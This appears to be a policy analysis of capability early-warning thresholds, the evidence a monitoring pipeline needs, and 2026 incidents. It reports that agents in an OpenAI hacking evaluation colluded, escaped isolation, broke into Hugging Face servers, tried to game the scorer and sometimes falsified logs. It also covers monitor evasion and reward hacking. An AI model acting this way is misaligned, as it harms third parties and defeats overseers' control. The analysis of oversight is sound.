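The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays the same from the alert to the threshold, but it has changed recently. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. It also found that METR's time horizon began to grow 40 percent faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the spread of models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

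If a company had set its buffer to allow ten months of work, a 40 percent speed-up would have left it about seven months, and a 90 percent speed-up little more than five. It would then have had to finish the work faster, pause, or run the model for several months without the planned safeguards.

Experts can also disagree about whether the trend has changed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats the growth of METR's time horizon from 2019 to 2025 as constant, although Epoch AI sees a break in the same measure. The paper's concern is that growth in spending on computing power may slow, which would slow the growth of ability too. A company that had planned for the past rate would then finish its safeguards early, which would be fairly harmless for safety. But the paper's model assumes there is no runaway process in which AI improves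 itself through better software alone, and a buffer based on past growth would fail worst if such a process occurred.

OpenAI's data from 2026 show how abruptly one measure can change. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If progress in dangerous abilities had sped up by the same factor, ten months of warning would have shrunk to six weeks.

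They probably did not speed up nearly as much. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that broader measures of capability showed no equivalent jump, and that researchers disagree about the reason. One plausible explanation, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, is that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and when it solved the problem it could apply two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the long-term rate of progress may not have changed much. But people preparing safeguards could infer little from an average over several years about when the gains would arrive.

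A new model may also skip the buffer entirely. The ability of a company's models rises in steps as each new model finishes training, and a step larger than the buffer can take the company from below the alert level to above the threshold. Anthropic's version 2.2 reduced this danger by monitoring models during pretraining as well as afterwards.

Some dangerous tasks might become possible suddenly even if the underlying skills improve gradually. If a task has ten steps and every step must succeed, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will complete the task in about 11 percent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete it in about 60 percent. A tester who measured only the individual steps would see a modest improvement.

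A more basic objection to measuring progress in doublings is that no scale exists on which one unit always represents the same increase in AI ability, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. Growth in task length is measured in doublings, but growth in an index such as Epoch AI's is measured in points added per year, so a developer using the index would subtract the buffer from the threshold. If the score rises by one point a month, ten months of work require a margin of ten points. Either calculation is valid on its own scale as long as the company states the threshold and the buffer in the same measure, but some of the most important thresholds have no measure.

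### The biology case of May 2025

Anthropic's main weapons threshold has no task length or index score, so the company could not calculate a starting point and had to decide what to do when the evidence was unclear. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to show that a model fell short of the threshold, instead of waiting for tests to show that the model had reached it. Anthropic predicted in a footnote that there might be "a substantial period" when it could neither demonstrate that its models were close to a threshold nor rule out the risk.

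That period had begun for biology by May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, starting with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic activated them as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. To limit misuse, it ran classifiers developed for the ASL-3 deployment standard on both the requests and the model's answers. It also activated the version of the security standard that had taken effect earlier that month, with the narrower treatment of insiders.

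Anthropic explained the ambiguity most fully in February 2026. By then, its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that a model posed little risk. But passing them did not show that the risk was high, because a person who receives a correct answer about laboratory work may still be unable to do the work, and a set of questions cannot measure how often that happens.

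To find out, Anthropic supported what it calls an extensive wet-lab trial, a study in a biology laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic did not say in its explanation how long the trial lasted. If a trial lasted six months and model ability doubled every four months, the newest models at the end would be nearly three times as capable as the one studied.

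Some results remain useful despite a delay of this kind. If a trial shows that an older model helps novices a great deal, the company can reasonably assume that a newer one helps at least as much. If the trial shows little help, the newer model might still be dangerous. Slow trials can therefore show that a current model is dangerous, but they can rarely rule the danger out, which is what version 2.2 required. They would be more useful for calibrating quicker tests. A company could use one long trial to learn which scores on a short test correspond to success in the laboratory, then give the short test to each new model. That would require short tests hard enough that current models do not pass most of them.

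The precaution was probably right. Anthropic reports that it could implement the ASL-3 safeguards with a reasonable burden on its operations. If Claude Opus 4 was well below the threshold, the company spent some money and presumably blocked some harmless questions. Releasing the model without the safeguards could have caused enormous harm if it was above the threshold. OpenAI followed similar reasoning in August 2026 when it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra.

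But the argument only works if the company can afford the safeguard and knows how to build it. For the highest level of security, designed to stop the most capable state attackers, Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that it is "currently not possible". A company with an ambiguous result at that level would have to stop or proceed without the protection, and a false alarm would have far worse consequences than in May 2025.

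Precaution also proved a poor way to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act. Instead, it had to decide under doubt, and it conceded that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A company that cannot prove its models are safe can reasonably protect them as a precaution, but a competitor can point out that the same tests do not prove any danger.

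Ambiguity has since spread to other thresholds and made decisions about them harder to check. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release that model under ASL-3, but that its decision process was breaking down and could not be relied on for the next major model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 judgement about the automation of AI research relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Developers have good reason to use such evidence when models pass the standard tests, but outsiders can then no longer tell from public results how close a threshold is.

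### Why training compute is a weak early signal

Before a training run begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use but can't yet test the model's behaviour. Compute was also once a fairly good guide to ability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining used to account for 90 to 99 percent of all training compute, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also rely heavily on training models on other models' outputs, generating artificial data, and using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. These methods can greatly improve a model, but the usual ways of counting compute often leave them out.

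Better algorithms make training compute an even weaker signal. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that algorithmic progress was gradually reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on a common scale, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations this year could be matched next year with about 1.7 × 10^25. A company's alarm set at a fixed amount of compute would therefore go off later and later relative to the danger.

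In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outside estimates had generally been much higher. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, had required developers to report models to the government at 10^26 operations, so an alarm set at that level would have missed some of the most capable models in the world.

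The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. A commenter in another LessWrong thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's very largest models having used more compute. The thread also reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which rules out the most obvious objection to it. The size of a single training run has become a poor guide to what the resulting model can do, but compute still matters to a developer as a whole. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

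Pretraining loss is a better signal than compute alone, because it also reflects improvements in data and algorithms. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone.

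Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit based on loss has a serious gap, because loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In Faisal's figures, three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 has a better (lower) loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, and they score 130, 133 and 140. Radar Digital cautions that the tests were run in somewhat different ways, but it is hard to see how that could account for the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

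Kaplan concludes that a model's loss tends to give a lower bound on its ability but not an upper bound. This makes loss poorly suited to a warning system, because a company needs an upper bound to rule out a danger. A model with an unremarkable loss may turn out to be very capable after reinforcement learning.

Companies could also distort the measure if much depended on it. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example: a developer could build a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, and its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary changes in training. A limit would also let unused improvements in algorithms pile up. If a company later lifted or broke the limit, its models could improve very quickly,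 and a safety buffer would have to allow for that. The paper still supports Pachocki's idea as one part of a larger system.

Kaplan prefers to combine an index of a fully trained model's ability, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how the company divides its computing power. These signals are closer to the dangers that thresholds describe, but the ability index and the evasion tests require an existing model, so they leave less time to act. Compute and loss are available earlier but are less accurate. A developer can still use them to decide when to test. An unexpectedly low loss halfway through pretraining is a reason to test sooner, but a developer shouldn't delay the tests because the loss looks ordinary.

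## What a monitoring system needs before a model runs

Early warning helps only if the developer uses the time to get safeguards working. When a model works as an agent inside the company, many other safeguards depend on monitoring, because staff cannot withdraw access or pause a run until they learn that something is wrong.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up a slow program. While searching the company's files, the agent finds another team's password and uses it to enter a system unrelated to its task. To stop the agent, the developer needs a log of the action, a monitor that examines the log, an alert that reaches someone, a reviewer who recognises the problem, and a person with the means and authority to halt the run. If any of these is missing, the agent carries on. The developer therefore has to show that every step works before the model starts, and each step needs different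 evidence.

### Recording the action

An agent's log, or transcript, typically contains its instructions, the commands it ran and their results. It may also include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Monitoring coverage is the share of a model's activity that the monitoring system examines, and later steps cannot make up for gaps in coverage.

A coverage figure means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its monitor covered more than 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic, but that figure does not measure coverage of training runs or tests of new models. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, a proposal from Apollo Research, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) want developers to defend a broader claim: "Monitors are deployed across all internal deployment contexts." Even that wording leaves unclear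 whether tests and training runs count as deployment contexts.

The most convincing evidence of a monitor's coverage would come from outside the monitoring team. The records of a company's computing clusters can show how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each model produced in a day. If the clusters produced 100 billion tokens and the monitor processed 85 billion, coverage is 85 percent and staff have 15 billion tokens to trace. A list of systems that the monitoring team writes from memory is weaker evidence, since the team will probably forget the same systems that its monitor misses.

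Forgetting to monitor even one system can matter a great deal. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the July evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In its report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI concluded that its newer monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

The agent must also be unable to change its log. Henry reports that METR found successful falsification, all of it small-scale, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated from that incident. A log is ready when a separate system writes it, the agent has no permission to alter it, and staff have tried to alter it from the agent's position and failed.

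### Examining the log

A large developer's agents produce far more text than people can read, so another AI model, the monitor, usually reviews it first. The monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful events in the reviewed activity that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that it flags. Making the monitor more sensitive can raise the detection rate, but it normally raises the false-alarm rate too, so a detection rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate at the same setting.

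To measure detection, testers need transcripts they already know are harmful. They can replay recorded incidents or write synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of action they fear. If a monitor catches all of 30 varied cases, its developer can be about 95 percent confident that it catches at least 90 percent of events like them. To show a detection rate of 99 percent with the same confidence, the developer needs about 300 cases without a miss. It is harder to establish that the test cases resemble what a real agent would do. A monitor that flags every incident employees have reported may still miss many others, because employees tend to notice the obvious cases.

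Apollo Research's proposal sets a demanding standard for monitors. They must detect any "rogue internal deployment", in which agents run inside the company but outside its control. Developers cannot reasonably wait for enough real cases to measure how well monitors do this, so most of the evidence has to come from staged cases.

A detection rate also applies only to the model on which someone measured it. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra, which reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", meaning that Astra's written reasoning was less useful to a monitor. OpenAI has warned that if later models show similar declines, it will soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

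Developers can rely less on a model's written reasoning by examining its internal activity. An activation probe is a small detector that checks the numbers inside a running model for a pattern that accompanies some behaviour. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, found a clear internal signal for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The company says its probes can detect this behaviour efficiently in real time.

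Google DeepMind's interpretability team had been less hopeful in December 2025. In a passage Henry quotes, the team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, long chains of thought and complicated environments. The two findings are compatible, because it is probably easier to detect one well-defined behaviour than to work out in general what a model is doing. A developer that relies on probes should have test results for each behaviour it claims to detect.

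Developers also need to decide whether to trust the monitor. They often build monitors from their own models, and a monitor built from the same model as the agent may have the same blind spots or treat the agent's misbehaviour as normal. Using the strongest available model is still defensible, because a weaker one may not understand what the agent is doing. A sensible compromise is to add a second monitor built from a different model and measure how often each catches what the other misses. Developers must also be careful about training the agent on the monitor's verdicts, since this could teach it to hide misbehaviour instead of avoiding it.

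### From the alert to a stop

An alert system is ready when its alerts reach someone who is on duty and knows what to do. The simplest way to check is to stage a harmful action, without telling the reviewers, and time the response. Timing should start when the agent acts rather than when the monitor raises a flag, because the monitor's delay may be the longest part.

OpenAI's August 2026 rules show how delays add up. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting concerning activity. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Even if everyone met these targets, an agent might continue for about an hour after detection, and one that acts every ten seconds would take 360 more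 actions in that time.

A one-hour delay in monitoring may be acceptable when harm builds up slowly or staff can undo it, but monitoring that slow does little good if the agent can copy the model's weights to an outside server in the first minute. To prevent such actions, the developer needs controls already in place, such as a network that blocks the transfer or a password store that the agent cannot open. Monitoring can then alert staff to the attempt.

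Reviewers need enough time and information to judge an alert. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had about 1,300 transcripts to investigate after the July break-in, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the evidence. Its staff had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for more capacity, and their limit eventually rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A company that expects to investigate incidents quickly should reserve this capacity beforehand.

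A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words. Reviewers can work in minutes only if the monitor directs them to the right passages, so their judgement depends partly on which passages it selects. METR had the same worry about the AI tools it used. A developer can measure the problem by mixing staged incidents with ordinary alerts and counting how many of the staged incidents reviewers dismiss. It should also give some reviewers the whole transcript to see whether their conclusions differ.

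Finally, reviewers need the authority to interrupt a run. OpenAI's rule handles unclear alerts well because they lead to a pause, just as an unclear test result brought safeguards forward under Anthropic's version 2.2. Reviewers would probably hesitate to interrupt an expensive run if they first had to prove that something was wrong. But "expected to pause" is still weaker than requiring the run to stop automatically unless someone clears it.

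Staff also need a way to carry out the decision. In OpenAI's September incident, the work continued long after a person began looking at the alert. Control Room, the stopping system the company announced in November, is meant to track work as well as stop it, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page. Tracking matters because one task may have started many processes on different machines, and staff can't stop processes they can't find. A company could show it is ready by halting real runs in unannounced drills and publishing how long each drill took from start to finish. It could also report how often reviewers stopped a run that turned out to be harmless. If that number is zero after a year of alerts, the reviewers may not feel free to use their authority.

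### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any company. Suppose a monitoring system covers 85 percent of agent activity, flags 90 percent of the harmful events in what it covers, and sends them to reviewers who judge 90 percent of them correctly. The share of harmful events that the company catches is

0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.6885

or about 69 percent. Nearly a third get through, even though each figure sounds fairly good. The table shows the effect of improving one part at a time.

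| Coverage | Detection | Correct review | Harmful events caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90% | 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 85% | 99% | 90% | 76% |
| 85% | 90% | 99% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

Coverage deserves attention first in this example because it is the weakest part. Even with a perfect monitor and perfect reviewers, the system could not catch more than 85 percent.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, so that harmful events are as likely to fall within the covered activity as harmless ones, and events that the monitor flags are no easier or harder to judge than any others. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. Harmful events may be more common in the uncovered systems if those systems are new and experimental. If only 60 percent of harmful events fall within the covered activity, the company catches about 49 percent of them, although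 its overall coverage is still 85 percent. The share caught may also be higher than the multiplication suggests, because the events that the monitor flags may be the blatant ones. If reviewers judge 98 percent of those correctly, the total rises to 75 percent.

The assumption matters even more when an agent misbehaves repeatedly. If an agent takes three harmful actions, and each has an independent 69 percent chance of being caught, the company has about a 97 percent chance of catching at least one. But if the agent does all its work on one system, the monitor covers either all three actions or none. The chance then falls to about 84 percent, and further misbehaviour can never raise it above 85 percent. A company that assumes independence could easily conclude that it will always catch persistent misbehaviour.

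False alarms determine how many reviewers the company needs. If the monitor examines one million harmless transcripts a day and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, it produces 1,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, these take 167 hours to review, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Filling 21 shifts every day of the week would take about 30 people working five days each, before allowing for holidays, illness or breaks.

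The average also doesn't account for bursts of alerts. Seven reviewers on duty could just keep up with 1,000 alerts spread evenly over 24 hours, or about 42 an hour. But if a software fault set off 200 extra alerts at once, those alone would occupy all seven for nearly five hours. A real emergency in the middle of that queue would wait far longer than 30 minutes unless the system sorted alerts by severity.

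Reviewers would also spend most of their time on false alerts. If ten harmful events occurred each day in the examined activity, the monitor would catch nine of them and raise 1,000 false alerts, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. People who have dismissed a hundred alerts in a row may not read the next one carefully. Reducing false alerts can therefore improve safety as well as save money, provided the monitor does not miss more real events as a result.

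OpenAI's early results suggest that a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent may be too pessimistic. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the company's monitor for coding agents had run for five months and examined tens of millions of transcripts. It had raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or about seven a day, many of them from deliberate tests. It had raised none at the highest level. If it examined 30 million transcripts, it raised a moderate-severity alert for about one in 30,000, a rate thirty times lower than in the example.

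The comparison is rough because the count leaves out less serious alerts. A low count could also mean either that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed things. This ambiguity is a reason for caution about OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), which includes monitoring during training and internal use among the company's measures of alignment. A fall in alerts is good news only if the company has recently tested that the monitor still works on the model being monitored.

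### How OpenAI's system grew

OpenAI extended its monitoring in stages, starting with the agents that write code for its staff.

| Published | Activity covered | Method |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Internal coding agents | A strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews transcripts and sends the more serious cases to people |
| August 2026 | RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol; all of Astra's work with tools | Detectors of internal activity, followed by increasingly powerful automated investigators |
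| October 2026 | Every RL run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra | Activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response |

OpenAI said in August that it had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored all training and other use involving tools. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two safety nonprofits, found that coverage was incomplete in July, with an estimated 75 to 94 percent of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models eligible for monitoring. The worked example's figure of 85 percent is therefore plausible for a leading company, at least before the August changes.

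OpenAI timed its monitoring better for Astra than for earlier models, because it added the wider monitoring requirement once it suspected the model had Critical cyber capability. It extended the monitoring to models at Sol's level, which is below Astra's, only after the July break-in exposed the gap.

The August rule starts at a lower level of capability than the October rule but applies only to training and evaluations with tools. The October rule covers every RL run and evaluation, which removes any argument about what counts as a tool, but it starts at Astra's level. If both remain in force, a model between Sol and Astra in capability could undergo RL without monitoring as long as it had no tools. That may be a reasonable risk, since a model without tools can do little damage directly. But a model can still learn bad habits in such a run and act on them later when it has tools.

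OpenAI also changed its method. In March, one strong model did most of the examining. The August system starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to systems that use more computation and look at tool use, available reasoning and the sequence of events. In October, OpenAI described four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by human review.

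Monitoring in layers saves computation. Suppose the first layer uses 1 percent as much computation as the work it monitors and passes on 5 percent of the activity. A second layer that uses twice as much computation as the work it examines, but examines only that 5 percent, adds 10 percent. A third layer that uses ten times as much as the work it examines, and examines 0.5 percent of the activity, adds 5 percent. The total is 16 percent, whereas running the second layer on everything would use 200 percent.

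The saving reduces detection, because an event that the first layer misses never reaches the better investigators. If three layers each pass on 95 percent of the harmful events they receive, together they catch about 86 percent. The developer can estimate the loss by sending a random sample of unflagged activity straight to the strongest layer. OpenAI's October account describes audits of current internal traffic, which could serve this purpose if the auditors also look at activity that the first layer did not flag.

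OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference is the computation a model uses to produce its output, including its attempts at tasks during RL. Some press accounts described the figure as 20 percent more computing for development as a whole, which is too high if much of that computing goes to pretraining and other work the monitor doesn't cover. OpenAI also noted that the figure varies considerably by type of work.

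Even so, 20 percent is a large ongoing use of computing power. This matters for the promise to build oversight first because a company that has assigned all its chips to a training run can switch on monitoring only by slowing the run or taking chips from other work. A monitor is ready only if the company has set aside enough computing power to run it at full scale, which a successful trial on a small sample does not show.

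### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose

Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6 also describes the company's internal monitoring. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its researchers had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, many of which the risk report describes. The researcher found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic had since repaired. METR judged that none seriously undermined the risk report's main claims. The exercise also produced transcripts of covert attacks, which are useful because Anthropic's own monitoring team did not design the attacks.

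This is better evidence than a description alone, but it covers only part of the system as it stood in early 2026. In August, Anthropic completed another risk report with a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section from the internal report alone. Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but it cannot establish how many events a monitor misses.

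Anthropic has reported how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but in its early reports it did not say how many of those flags passed later filters and reached a person. Outsiders therefore knew the detection rate at one stage but could not calculate the overall rate. OpenAI said in its early reports that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently, but that is a fairly easy test. Both companies could fill these gaps by tracking each synthetic attack from the first flag to the final decision, then publishing the share that stayed flagged through every step and how long each step took.

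Google DeepMind took part in a METR assessment, published in May 2026, of whether AI agents could start rogue deployments inside AI companies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* lists OpenAI and Meta among the other participants. This gave Google DeepMind some outside scrutiny, but the company does not appear to have published an account of its own monitoring as detailed as OpenAI's, which includes figures for coverage, response times and cost. The lack of detail doesn't show that its monitoring is worse, but outsiders have less evidence for judging any claim by Google DeepMind that its safeguards are ready.

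Companies have a reasonable argument for keeping some of this information private. A precise map of unmonitored systems would help an attacker, and a capable model might learn from it too, since developers train models on large amounts of public text. Overall figures are much less sensitive. A company can publish that it monitors 85 percent of its agents' activity without naming the systems where the rest occurs, and let outside evaluators inspect the list of unmonitored systems in private.

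## Cases in which capabilities arrived before safeguards

Since 2025, AI companies have disclosed several failures in which a safeguard was not in place when it was needed. In some, the safeguard existed but nobody had switched it on. In others, staff wrongly believed that a test environment was sealed, or they relied on a rule when nobody was checking compliance. In two older cases, the companies published their safety evidence only after releasing the model to the public.

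| What went wrong | Case | Missing safeguard | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard existed but did not run | OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, July 2026 | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning and actions | Nine days from the first command on Hugging Face's servers until OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |
| The test environment was not sealed | Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, disclosed July to September 2026 | A working barrier between the test and the internet | Anthropic's disclosures stretched over six weeks |
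| Nobody was checking a rule | Accidental grading of models' reasoning at OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed in 2026 | An automatic check on what graders could read | OpenAI found the fault by scanning old training runs |
| The evidence followed the release | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, 2025 | A published safety report | 22 days and 42 days after release |

Carelessness would be a simpler explanation for most of these cases. If it is the whole explanation, the companies need better-run engineering teams, and a promise to build oversight first would add little. A failure that staff could have prevented with the tools and knowledge they already had suggests carelessness. If the same mistake would have been harmless with a weaker model, then growing capability made it dangerous, which is the problem that building oversight first is supposed to solve. A single case can involve both carelessness and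 growing capability.

The sample is skewed, because it contains only failures that companies found and disclosed. A company with poor monitoring would have fewer to report.

### The monitor that OpenAI did not switch on

In early July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*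 (2026).

The attack did not improve the agents' scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a dishonest way to produce the answers, but they believed that the scorer would check their method and disqualify them, although OpenAI's version of the test did not make that check.

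To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out the classifiers that stop its public models from doing dangerous cybersecurity work. It also ran the agents without the standing instructions used in its products and without auto-review, in which a second model examines risky actions before they happen. It did not run its chain-of-thought monitors either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these monitors already covered many frontier RL runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents.

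The purpose of the test justifies leaving out the classifiers and perhaps the instructions, because both affect what a model will attempt. It does not justify leaving out the monitors, because a monitor that reads transcripts and alerts staff does not affect a model's score unless someone stops the run.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged the mistake in August. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), he explained that OpenAI had tools for detecting what a model intended to do but did not use them in the evaluation because it had underestimated this system. Until then, OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. It evidently did not put this test in that category, even though it was asking an unusually persistent model to hack software with its usual protections removed.

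OpenAI claims that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is about the system it had deployed by late August. During its investigation, the company had used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so the system available in early July might have done worse.

Still, the agents did little to hide their intentions in their reasoning. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but decided that the goal came first. Others read the message board, concluded that the activity was wrong and refused to take part. A monitor that could read this reasoning would have had plenty of evidence of the attack.

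### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to intervene even without those monitors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or security tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the incident of 5 July |
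| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
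| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face break-in the next day |

OpenAI's agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until 20 July, 55 days after agents had first reached the internet without permission. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the monitoring was inadequate and did not alert the researchers running the test.

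The response to the 27 June alert is strong evidence of carelessness. Responders knew what the agents were doing and which test they belonged to, but let them continue. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board. Better monitoring would have produced more alerts, but someone would still have had to act on them. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, calls keeping close track of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

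There is also good evidence that OpenAI was unprepared for its agents' growing ability. The company had tested its isolation, but the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws. A weaker model with the same impossible task would probably have failed and stopped. OpenAI's incident plan also lacked a specific procedure for misbehaving agents. Such a procedure is part of oversight infrastructure, and because it was not ready in time, on-call staff had to judge an unfamiliar kind of event for themselves.

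This reasoning can go too far, because almost any negligence can be described as a "missing procedure". The dates help to separate the two. In May, OpenAI was dealing with something new. By 5 July, it knew that agents in this same test had taken control of an internal service, and two days later it restarted cybersecurity tests without the reasoning monitors it already had. The failure to monitor after 5 July looks much more like carelessness than the result of an unforeseeable jump in capability.

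In either case, a rule barring any test of the research model until the monitors were running could have helped, because nobody would have had to recognise how dangerous this particular test was. But OpenAI runs such tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a company that waits for the results before adding safeguards will always run the test before they are in place. To follow such a rule, the company has to assume that an untested model is dangerous and remove only the protections that would distort the measurement.

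Outsiders can't fully settle how much carelessness contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. This omission is serious because the reason for letting the test continue on 27 June matters more to this question than almost anything the agents did. METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic.

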